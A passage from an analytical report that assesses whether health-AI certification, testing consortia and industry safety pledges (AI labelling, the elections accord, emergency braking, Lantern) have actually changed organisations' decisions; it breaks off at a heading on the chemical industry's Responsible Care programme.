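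One early award is also weak evidence of uptake. The Joint Commission's health-data certificate opened on 1 January 2024, and *Inova First in Nation to Achieve Responsible Use of Health Data Certification* (2024) announced the first award that December, a much longer wait than for the AI certificate. The faster start for AI could reflect strong demand or a single well-prepared applicant. As of December 2026, the Joint Commission does not appear to have said how many organisations have applied for the AI certificate or failed to earn it.

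### URAC and the American College of Radiology

URAC, another independent accreditor, launched a programme in 2025 for developers and users of health care AI. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reported the first three awards in August. They went to Guidehealth, which runs population health services; RediMinds, which sells AI consulting and helps resolve payment disputes; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy. Like the Joint Commission, URAC assesses how an organisation manages AI in its daily work.

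RediMinds is the only one of the three with clearly reported changes. URAC's evaluation prompted it to formalise its rules on "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. RediMinds restricted what data employees could enter into public chatbots and expanded its disclosures about its own use of AI. At Guidehealth, URAC verified human oversight of AI in nurses' care management and in communication with patients, but Pennic does not say whether Guidehealth had to add any of it. SandsRx earned its accreditation for using AI in pharmacy work while safeguarding patient data.

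RediMinds and URAC both have an interest in making the evaluation sound demanding. The account is still fairly believable, because by crediting URAC with prompting new rules, RediMinds also admits that its old ones were incomplete. The new limits on chatbots would count as a changed deployment decision if employees followed them. Checking this would require comparing what employees typed into chatbots before and after the rule. Even if they complied, the change was in how one small company's staff use general-purpose tools, not in a decision about AI that treats patients.

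The American College of Radiology runs a narrower programme, ARCH-AI, which has recognised imaging centres since 2024. To be recognised, a centre needs an AI governance group, an inventory of its algorithms and a way to monitor their performance. The college also has a registry, Assess-AI, in which centres can compare an algorithm's results with those from other sites. This could expose a model that works badly at one hospital, which a review of procedures might miss. Such comparisons are easier in imaging than in most of medicine because radiologists' reports on each scan can be used to check the algorithm. But recognition alone does not show that a centre has changed or switched off an algorithm because of what it found.

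### Who might rely on a certificate

The best argument for certification is that others may come to rely on it. *AI Governance in Health Care*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that a certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice in court or before a regulator, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny as industry norms settle. The firm sells advice on AI governance and cites no case in which a court, regulator or insurer gave weight to a certificate, though such a case would be surprising so soon after the launch.

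Patients have filed proposed class actions claiming that providers used AI note-taking software to record their visits without proper consent. A certified hospital could show that an outside reviewer had examined its consent procedures. But as with test records, the certification file could help the patient's lawyers if staff had ignored those procedures. A certificate would therefore most help hospitals that follow their policies, which is the right incentive if courts examine it closely.

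There is less evidence that buyers care about certification. Aaron Miri, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health, said in the launch announcement that his organisation and many others had long awaited the certificate. This suggests that hospitals want it, but it doesn't show that insurers will pay certified hospitals more or that health systems will refuse uncertified vendors. If either happened, organisations with weak procedures would have a reason to apply, and certification would be much more likely to change what they do.

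The case against certification is mostly that some organizations may be unable to afford it. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say they tried to limit the burden by avoiding prescriptive standards and making changes after asking the field how much work would be involved. This should help small clinics, but it also makes the certificate harder to interpret. If a rural clinic and a large network can pass with very different amounts of testing, an insurer cannot treat their certificates as equivalent.

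Small clinics may struggle anyway. CHAI's own slides describe community health centres as having limited IT, overstretched compliance staff, high turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors, yet the first steps they suggest include adding AI terms to contracts and requiring vendors to be open about their training data. A large network has more bargaining power. Hackensack, for example, negotiated extensively over the vendor contract its reviewer chose, though Klein did not say what terms it won. A small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or go without the product. It could share staff and contracts with its peers, as CHAI suggests, but someone would have to organise and pay for that.

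Hackensack's size is consistent with this concern, but one award is weak evidence. The national hospital survey is stronger evidence, because independent hospitals were already much less likely than those in large systems to evaluate their models. If certification mainly rewards hospitals that have the staff to evaluate models, it could give them a marketing advantage without improving care.

CHAI may also have a financial interest in how hospitals prepare for certification. Its playbooks are meant to prepare them for the certificate, and it says the governance software companies in its partner programme will match their products to the playbooks' controls. If any of these companies share revenue with CHAI, as some startups do, CHAI will earn money when hospitals buy their software to meet standards it helped write. The standards could still be good, but CHAI should disclose the terms so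 that hospitals can judge whether each control was included to benefit patients or to increase sales.

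## Pilots and reviews in which deployment decisions can be observed

A certificate can show that a hospital tests its AI, but rarely what the hospital did when a tool tested badly. That requires a record of what the organisation intended to deploy, what a review found and what the organisation did next, and few public cases include all three. In the clearest cases, hospitals changed their plans because of their own findings, or a vendor changed its product after independent researchers criticised it. Consortia have mostly helped organisations adopt tools they had already chosen.

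### The Health AI Partnership Practice Network

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has run the Health AI Partnership, a consortium of more than 35 health care organisations and partners, since 2021. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the partnership's first workshop, held in February 2023. The organisers kept out software vendors, regulators and journalists so that hospitals could talk openly about bias in their own models.

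Its most practical project is the Practice Network, which gave four community health centres and one community hospital a year of free help with their first AI tool, starting in September 2024. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) lists what each one chose.

| Site | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Health centre, Minneapolis | Epic's no-show model | Predict missed appointments |
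| Health centre, Flagstaff, Arizona | AI scribe | Draft notes from recorded visits |
| Health centre, Cleveland, Texas | AI scribe | Draft notes from recorded visits |
| Health centre, San Diego | FDA-approved screening tool | Detect eye disease caused by diabetes |
| Community hospital, Raleigh, North Carolina | Epic Sepsis V2 | Warn of sepsis |

Ten experienced organisations, including health systems, a law firm and a health-records vendor, mentored the sites alongside Duke. Each site got its own project plan, one-to-one mentoring and office hours with specialists. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report*, the mentors helped sites decide how to measure a tool's accuracy, estimate whether it would pay for itself and set up teams to oversee it. All five sites decided to tell patients about the AI, and several used surveys or focus groups to find out what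 worried them.

Three of the five had piloted their tools by the end of the programme, and the other two were preparing to. Participants' own ratings of their organisations' AI knowledge rose by 53%. These figures don't show whether the tools worked, or whether the mentoring led any site to reject or alter a product.

An independent evaluation might answer those questions. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, October 2025) reported that one was under way but named neither the evaluator nor the design. As of December 2026, no findings appear to be public. Five sites are too few for statistical analysis, but the partnership chose them from a competitive pool. The unsuccessful applicants would make a useful comparison group because they had also wanted help, and researchers could ask them what they deployed without it.

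Gulamali and colleagues base their case for this kind of help partly on an earlier federal programme that helped small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of its participants had adopted all or part of a record system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that wanted electronic records were probably more likely to sign up, which could explain much of the gap. The researchers also argue that evaluations should measure safe and effective use, not just adoption, and that a good programme would end spending on tools that create no value. The published results of the Practice Network do not yet meet that standard.

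Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* gives more detail about the Flagstaff site, North Country Healthcare, which runs 13 clinics across northern Arizona. In it, the physician Jennifer Cortes explains that many clinicians were already using ChatGPT and other free tools on their own, and that she wanted an official scribe with safeguards. The pilot was delayed until May 2025. Clinics had connection problems almost daily, their record system's vendor was ending support for their version, and the chief information officer and compliance director had both left. Work on AI governance also exposed weak rules for handling data in general, which the organisation then had to improve.

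The partnership probably helped turn unofficial use into an organised pilot, and its experts partly filled in for the missing compliance director. But Cortes had started looking for a tool before she joined the network, and she described obstacles in infrastructure, staffing and money, not in any test of the scribe.

Two of the five sites chose Epic products, and the network's office hours covered Epic's evaluation software and support services. This expertise was useful, but a vendor is poorly placed to advise a hospital against buying its product.

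### Testing a model without revealing it

The shared tests that came closest to CHAI's abandoned assurance labs had to protect both patient records and vendors' models. Hospitals can't freely give patient records to vendors, and vendors may not want hospitals to see how their models work. BeeKeeperAI's EscrowAI software is designed to keep both secret during a test.

The hospital, or data steward, prepares a dataset and keeps it encrypted in its own cloud account. The vendor puts its model in an encrypted container. When someone requests a test, the software creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. After the system checks that this environment is genuine, the records and the model enter it, and the software decrypts them only there. The model then makes predictions that the evaluators can compare with what happened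 to the patients. According to BeeKeeperAI, the hospital and the vendor cannot see each other's material during the run, and BeeKeeperAI cannot see either's. A ledger records which versions of the model and data each test used.

This protects secrets but cannot guarantee a good test. If a hospital had labelled many heart-failure patients as healthy, the model's score would be misleading, and the vendor could not check the records to find out why.

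Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied the heart-failure data. The service launched without any models to test. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, told Fierce Healthcare that this was because many startups were less ready than they claimed, and because another validation "could create waves" for companies already selling a product. If so, vendors whose products are most likely to do badly in testing will be the least likely to volunteer.

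CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* page now describes EscrowAI as actively used to validate models. But there appears to be no published result from the heart-failure work, and no report of a hospital that bought, rejected or altered a product because of it. A hospital could not use the service to test a product on its own patients.

CHAI's certification may not have made much difference to the project either. BeeKeeperAI had worked with Mount Sinai for years and had announced its partnership with Morehouse separately. Mount Sinai's medical school is also an investor in the company, as Healthcare Innovation's *Morehouse, Mount Sinai Turn to Collaboration Platform for Rapid AI Development* (2025) disclosed.

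### The American Heart Association's lab

The American Heart Association's lab has produced a public result. The association opened the lab in October 2025 with Dandelion Health, a company that holds de-identified patient data. Developers pay for a review in which Dandelion tests the model and a panel of experts then adds clinical recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that Dandelion can also assemble records that resemble a particular hospital's patients. For example, a vendor hoping to sell to a rural hospital could show how its model performs on older, poorer patients. Testing on these records is less reliable than testing at the hospital, which may record data differently, but it could help hospitals that cannot run their own tests.

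In July 2026 the vendor Ultromics announced the lab's report on EchoGo Heart Failure, an algorithm that looks for a type of heart failure that standard imaging can miss. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) gives the main estimates, including that EchoGo could have found the disease 263 days earlier on average among patients whose diagnosis would otherwise have come late. For every 10,000 patients, earlier treatment could save 477 lives over five years, and a health system could gain up to $1.9 million in revenue.

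The figures for lives and revenue are modelled rather than observed. They rest on assumptions about what doctors do after the algorithm flags a patient and how much earlier treatment helps. The second assumption matters a great deal, because drug trials in this type of heart failure have shown clearer effects on hospital admissions than on deaths.

The association's venture arm has invested in Ultromics, although the association says the lab operates independently of the fund. Also, a developer that pays for a review and gets a bad result has little reason to announce it. Ultromics presents the report as a way to build hospitals' trust, but the announcement doesn't name any hospital that bought EchoGo because of it. If a hospital does buy EchoGo because of the report, the lab will have influenced a deployment decision by speeding up adoption, which will help patients only if the modelled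 benefits are real.

### Independent research on the Epic sepsis model

The Raleigh hospital chose the second version of a model whose first version independent researchers had found to work badly. Epic supplied the first version with its health-record software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that it had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

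AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 2, 5 and 6. The patient with sepsis scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

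A nurse also needs to know how many alerts will be false, which depends on the score that triggers an alert and on how common sepsis is. The Michigan results below are for the alert threshold the researchers examined.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the hospital stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Doctors had already begun treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

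Michigan had switched the alerts off in April 2020, more than a year before the study appeared, so its publication cannot have caused that decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to the pandemic, which changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. There appears to be no public count of other hospitals that turned the model off or changed its settings after the study appeared.

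The vendor's response is easier to trace. Epic at first disputed the study, arguing that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients. In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed the data it used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended training it on a hospital's own data before clinical use. The research and press coverage probably contributed, since the changes closely match the criticisms, though Epic might have revised an ageing product anyway.

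Epic has also released open-source software that hospitals can use to test models on their own records. Duke and the University of Wisconsin tried it on Epic's readmission prediction model, which both had been using since 2017. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation concluded that hospitals with few resources could use the software too.

The Michigan researchers did not need a consortium for their study. They had access to the hospital's records and the model's scores, named the product, and published the numbers regardless of whether Epic approved. A vendor that pays for a confidential test can keep a poor result private, so it is under much less pressure to improve the product.

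An alert with a low AUROC at one hospital may still be worth having. Gulamali and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, only one of which found a benefit. They argue that the result depends on how well a hospital fits the tool into its staff's work.

### Reviews inside Stanford and Duke

Some large hospitals review AI tools before launching them. Stanford Health Care calls its reviews FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessments. Reviewers look for ethical problems, simulate how many patients would benefit given the staff available to act on the predictions, estimate costs, and plan how to monitor the tool. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) reports on assessments of six tools, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four had not necessarily failed, because a hospital can also delay a useful tool for lack of money or staff.

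Duke University's health system uses a committee process to oversee algorithms through development, silent testing, a trial of their effectiveness and general use. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) reported that Duke was managing 52 models this way. This total is not comparable with Stanford's six because it counts all models under oversight, some of which may have been far from deployment. It also does not show how many models Duke approved, altered or stopped.

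One of Duke's tests shows more clearly how a review can change a decision. Duke's innovation institute built a model to predict sepsis in children, trained on records of 17,491 hospital encounters. The model looked excellent on 6,545 later encounters, with an AUROC of 0.86. The developers then ran a silent trial, in which it made live predictions that did not affect patients' care. Balu and Hasan report that the model produced 30 alarms a day instead of the expected two, including one for almost every emergency department patient within an hour of arrival.

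Duke traced the fault to label leakage: the data contained clues to the outcome that would not be available in real use. The developers retrained the model without one of its processing steps. On past records, its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78, but the area under its precision–recall curve fell from 0.48 to 0.01. This curve shows the share of alarms that are correct as a model catches more of the cases, and an area of 0.01 means that nearly all alarms would be false. Much of the original model's apparent accuracy had probably come from the leak.

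A hospital could have tested the original model only on past records, deployed it, and truthfully reported in the national survey that it had evaluated the model for accuracy. The silent trial exposed the fault before the alarms could reach clinicians.

Duke has also introduced a model that warns of deterioration in adult patients. It went live at Duke University Hospital in June 2025 and at Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026, while Duke Regional Hospital was still validating it. Duke's institute runs the Health AI Partnership and uses the children's sepsis trial as a teaching example there. The consortium therefore seems to be spreading Duke's methods to other hospitals, and is less likely to be why Duke adopted them.

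### Shared monitoring

Hospitals can compare results across sites in Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry, to help tell whether a failing model is faulty or something has changed locally. Suppose an algorithm for finding brain bleeds usually agrees with radiologists on 92% of scans. If agreement falls to 80% at one hospital, the cause may be a new scanner there. If it falls at every hospital after a software update, the update is the more likely cause, and the vendor should fix it.

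Radiologists can be wrong, so disagreement is a reason to investigate, not proof of an error. The college does not appear to have reported any case in which the registry led a hospital to withdraw an algorithm or a vendor to fix one, though hospitals and vendors may not announce such changes.

In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors and near misses. Hospitals already used the network to report faulty medical devices. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also describes an ECRI survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about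 care.

Another 35% were unsure whether any errors had occurred. Staff cannot report errors they don't notice, so the network will probably miss many. It could still be useful if several hospitals reported the same fault and ECRI warned the rest. As of December 2026, the expanded network does not appear to have led to any publicly reported product fix or withdrawal, but it has had little more than three months to do so.

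### Observed decisions and their likely causes

| Decision | Likely cause | Role of a consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Three Practice Network sites piloted an AI tool | The sites' own plans, plus mentoring | Probably made the pilots easier or faster |
| All five Practice Network sites told patients about the AI | Concern for patients' trust, plus mentors' advice | Plausible contribution |
| North Country delayed its scribe pilot | Probably poor connectivity, staff losses and lack of money | Helped the site prepare, but did not cause the delay |
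| Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in 2020 | Spurious alerts during the pandemic | None known |
| Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 | Probably independent research and press coverage | None known |
| Stanford moved two of six assessed tools towards use | Its internal review | None known |
| Duke retrained its sepsis model for children | Its own silent trial | None known; the Health AI Partnership later taught the method |
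| Duke introduced its deterioration model one hospital at a time | Validation and changes to staff routines at each site | None known |

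## Outside checks on industry pledges in cars, media and child safety

In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the light vehicles they made for the US market, and all had done so by 2023. The technology detects a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not. Outsiders could count how many cars had it, whereas hospitals rarely publish what they do with an AI model that tests badly. Outsiders have also counted how often social media platforms label AI-made images, and the platforms did worse than the carmakers. Outsiders have been able to count much less under the 2024 accord on AI in elections, or in Lantern, a programme through which companies warn each other about people who sexually exploit children.

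### The emergency braking pledge

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, brokered the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) sets out the terms. Each company would equip at least 95% of its cars and trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year ending in August 2023. It also had to attest that its system worked, but the standard was low. The system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

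IIHS and NHTSA published regular updates on each company's progress, and Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, helped monitor it. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* put the overall share of vehicles with the feature at about half for the year to August 2018. NHTSA reported that four companies had met the target a year later. The following update, IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, listed ten. General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche made similar jumps.

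The carmakers reported these percentages themselves, but a false figure would have been risky because buyers and reviewers can see whether a model comes with the brakes.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had reached at least 93% by August 2018, so they probably needed little encouragement. Carmakers also wanted good ratings, and both IIHS and Consumer Reports reward models with better emergency braking. The best evidence that the pledge mattered is that four companies each gained 24 to 26 percentage points in the last year before the deadline. New model launches could explain part of that, but probably not all four jumps at once.

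General Motors also seems to have concentrated on the vehicles that counted towards the target. Those weighing between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds did not count until the production year starting in September 2025. In 2023 the company had the brakes on 98% of its light vehicles but only 6% of these heavier ones. Weight alone is a poor explanation for the gap, because Ford had equipped 78% of its heavier vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs. General Motors would have met the target even with the heavier vehicles included, because they were too small a part of its output to pull the total below 95%.

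IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It based this estimate on its finding that automatic braking combined with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes. However, the pledge can be credited only with crashes prevented in cars that would otherwise have lacked automatic braking. For example, if 95% of new cars had it but 80% would have had it anyway, the pledge would account for 15 of the 95 percentage points, or about a sixth of the crashes the technology prevented in those cars.

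A much stricter federal rule followed in 2024. It requires systems that work at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's administrator says that the brakes are already standard on almost all light vehicles but that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in poor light. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called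 the delay unnecessary. A court challenge to the rule is on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

The pledge therefore spread a basic version of the technology years before any law required it, but gave carmakers no reason to build a better one. It may also have made a strict rule seem less urgent. If NHTSA would otherwise have acted sooner, the crash estimate overstates the pledge's net benefit.

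Developers of self-driving cars have not made pledges that are as easy to count. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which carmakers formed in 2019, publishes best practices on topics such as training the safety drivers who supervise test vehicles. Since 2017, NHTSA has invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments describing their approach to subjects such as cybersecurity and crash protection. Developers choose what to disclose and the assessments have no pass mark, so a count of published assessments would measure only formal adoption.

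### How AI labels get lost

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a digital file came from. When someone uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flooded street, for example, the tool creates a record that labels the picture as AI-made and includes a hash, a short code computed from the picture's contents. The tool then signs the record with a private cryptographic key and embeds it in the file. A social media platform can recompute the hash and check the signature, and at least one of these checks will fail if anyone has altered the picture or the record. A valid record shows which tool or organisation signed it, but not whether the scene is real.

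Some AI tools never add the record, users can strip it out, and platforms often delete it when they process an upload. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the record. Its backup is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content, which software can use to find a copy stored elsewhere.

Even when the record survives the upload, the platform may not look for it. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media technical standards body IPTC, compared which metadata platforms seemed to read in March 2026. Instagram read a simpler tag used by Meta's AI tool, but not C2PA records. LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but missed the more complex C2PA records in Google's files. A senior Adobe official who helps lead C2PA acknowledged that a platform can also read a record without showing it to users.

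Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its AI tool did not seem to be adding C2PA records that March. Meta's membership looks like symbolic adoption for that product, although the company did mark the files in another way.

### Audits of AI labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported the results of its first audit in October 2025. It had published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

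Two 2026 audits give AI-labeling rates by platform. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March, is based on a reporter's posts of more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
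|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two audits used different files, so the size of Instagram's improvement is uncertain, but at least part of it is probably real. In September Instagram labelled every file from Google, OpenAI and Grok, and nearly all such files carry the C2PA records that Instagram had seemed to ignore in March. The platforms could still have done better without new technology, because 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free checking tools could detect.

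It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to C2PA. The September test took place seven weeks after EU rules began requiring AI companies to put machine-readable marks on their output, though existing systems had a four-month grace period. A separate EU law treats labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to society. Platforms therefore had good reason to improve their labelling by then, whether or not they belonged to C2PA.

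Google, Meta and TikTok are C2PA members, and together their platforms labelled 29 of 42 uploads (69%), while X labelled 41%. Twitter belonged to the coalition until Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, according to a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. X is also the only one of the four platforms that does not explicitly require creators to label AI content. A company that cares less about labels is more likely both to leave C2PA and to label less, so the gap may be a selection effect rather than a result of membership.

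These tests probably overstate how well the platforms perform, because the auditors uploaded fresh files with most of their signals intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with AI-related terms, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

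Labels also tend not to stay with a file when it is moved. When the researchers downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were missing, and only TikTok consistently embedded a record of its own label. The Washington Post had earlier found that none of the platforms it tested kept the C2PA data on a video.

Platforms may have a commercial reason to go slowly on labelling, since some studies find that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. It is also unclear how much complete labelling would help. Labels can help people recognise AI content, but they can also make misleading AI content more believable when it has no label.

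### The 2024 AI elections accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, among them to assess their models for election risks, detect and label deceptive content, and be open with the public about their work. The accord set no benchmarks and did not require signatories to report progress. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also noted that half of the signatories had already made many of the same or similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023. That overlap makes it harder to credit the accord with what those companies did next.

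A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what signatories had reported. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies in May 2024, and 85% replied. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website that September, and 12 of the 27 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported all three times. On average, the reports covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

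The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, but these ratings are weak evidence of what companies did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted companies' claims as true. About two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not sent a report. Google got two different ratings for educating the public, presumably for the same work described differently. Its vague website update was rated "partly met", while its letter to Warner, which mentioned a €25 million investment in media literacy, was rated "met".

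A company that did a lot but reported little would therefore score badly, and one that exaggerated could score well. To address this, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) was still asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections, and it called for effective implementation because "policies are not enough".

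### How Lantern passes on warnings

There is much better evidence that Lantern has changed decisions, though these decisions concern user accounts and not the deployment of AI systems. The Tech Coalition, an industry group of 60 companies that works on child safety, launched the programme in 2023. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants, including three financial institutions.

Suppose one company finds a user distributing child abuse images. It acts against the account, reports any crime to the authorities and uploads a "signal" to Lantern. This could be a username, an email address, a web link, or a hash that lets others recognise the same image. A second company searches its own service for a match. Lantern does not close accounts automatically, so the second company has to investigate and decide whether the user has broken its rules. It can then report back on what it did.

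In one case, Meta shared signals from an investigation into the production and sale of abuse material. The payments company Block used them to find 18 linked Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* says Block would have struggled to connect the payments with child abuse without Meta's information. Police later confirmed that this information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. Few cases can be traced like this from one member's information to another member's decision.

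In a small pilot, one company sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the recipient took action against 73.5% of them, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Most of these leads were evidently good, although the recipient might have found some of the users without help.

The annual totals are harder to interpret.

| Lantern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
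| Signals with account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Actions against accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Actions against pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Actions against web links | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The number of signals companies shared through Lantern more than tripled in 2025, to nearly a million, and more companies reported results. But actions against accounts fell by 69%, so the rise in signals is a poor measure of Lantern's success. Much of the drop is probably due to a change in the type of signal shared. Signals with account information, the most direct way to find an offender, fell by 87%, while links and hashes rose sharply. The Tech Coalition acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants companies to send more of them. It also warns that the totals reflect changes in how companies use signals and track the results.

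The Tech Coalition calls its totals a minimum because reporting is voluntary. It excludes actions by the company that sent the signal and describes the rest as results that collaboration made possible. But a company might have caught some of the same offenders later through its own work. The published totals also omit how many signals led to no action and how many users successfully appealed. The coalition publishes results only for the programme as a whole, so readers can't tell which companies acted.

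Nobody outside the industry can check Lantern's figures. The programme does not admit researchers, charities or police, partly because the data are sensitive. The consultancy BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights, advised the coalition to look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers as Lantern matured. Small errors suggest an audit would help. The 2025 report gives the number of accounts as both 31,504 and 31,485, and Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* swaps the figure for content with the figure for links.

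Lantern enforces some of its own conditions. Members must complete yearly training and a compliance review, and in 2024 one company, which the coalition did not name, had to leave because it could not meet the requirements.

### Four features compared

| Case | Countable target | Named counter | Results by company | Cost to the member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 95% of light vehicles by a fixed date | IIHS and NHTSA, using carmakers' figures | Yes | Equipment in every car, partly offset by better safety ratings |
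| AI labels | None, though outsiders can count labels | None; journalists and academics chose to do it | Yes, from the audits | Engineering work and perhaps lower engagement |
| Elections accord | None | None; the Brennan Center reviewed companies' reports | Yes, but for reporting more than conduct | Little to sign, more to carry out |
| Lantern | None | Tech Coalition, using members' reports | No | Free to join, but needs trained investigators |

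The braking pledge had a countable target, a named party to do the counting, and results for each company. Every member met the target, though this meant fitting equipment to millions of cars. Outsiders can count AI labels just as easily, but no platform has promised to label 95% of AI content by a certain date, so a rate of 60% breaks no specific promise. The elections accord had even less that outsiders could check.

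Lantern's members act on warnings without a public target or a published ranking, so public targets aren't always necessary. The members probably act because a good warning helps a company remove someone it already wants to remove. With labels, a platform bears the cost but much of the benefit goes to the public. Outside counting may therefore matter most when a pledge commits members to act against their commercial interests. AI companies that share information about failures may be more like Lantern's members, at least when the information helps the recipient protect its own systems.

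Four cases suggest this pattern but cannot prove it, because they differ in many other ways, including the maturity of the technology and the threat of regulation. The carmakers may also have accepted a precise target because they already expected to meet it, in which case the target partly reflected their commitment rather than causing it. C2PA could provide a better test by asking its members to label a fixed share of AI-made uploads by a set date and paying an outside auditor to publish the results. Any refusals would also be informative.

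## Measured effects of older industry safety bodies

The US chemical industry offers an unusually good test of whether joining a safety programme changes what companies do. Some companies joined the industry's programme, Responsible Care, and many did not. Since 1987, both groups' plants have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the federal government. Researchers have used these reports to compare members with non-members over many years, which nobody can yet do for AI consortia.

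### Responsible Care

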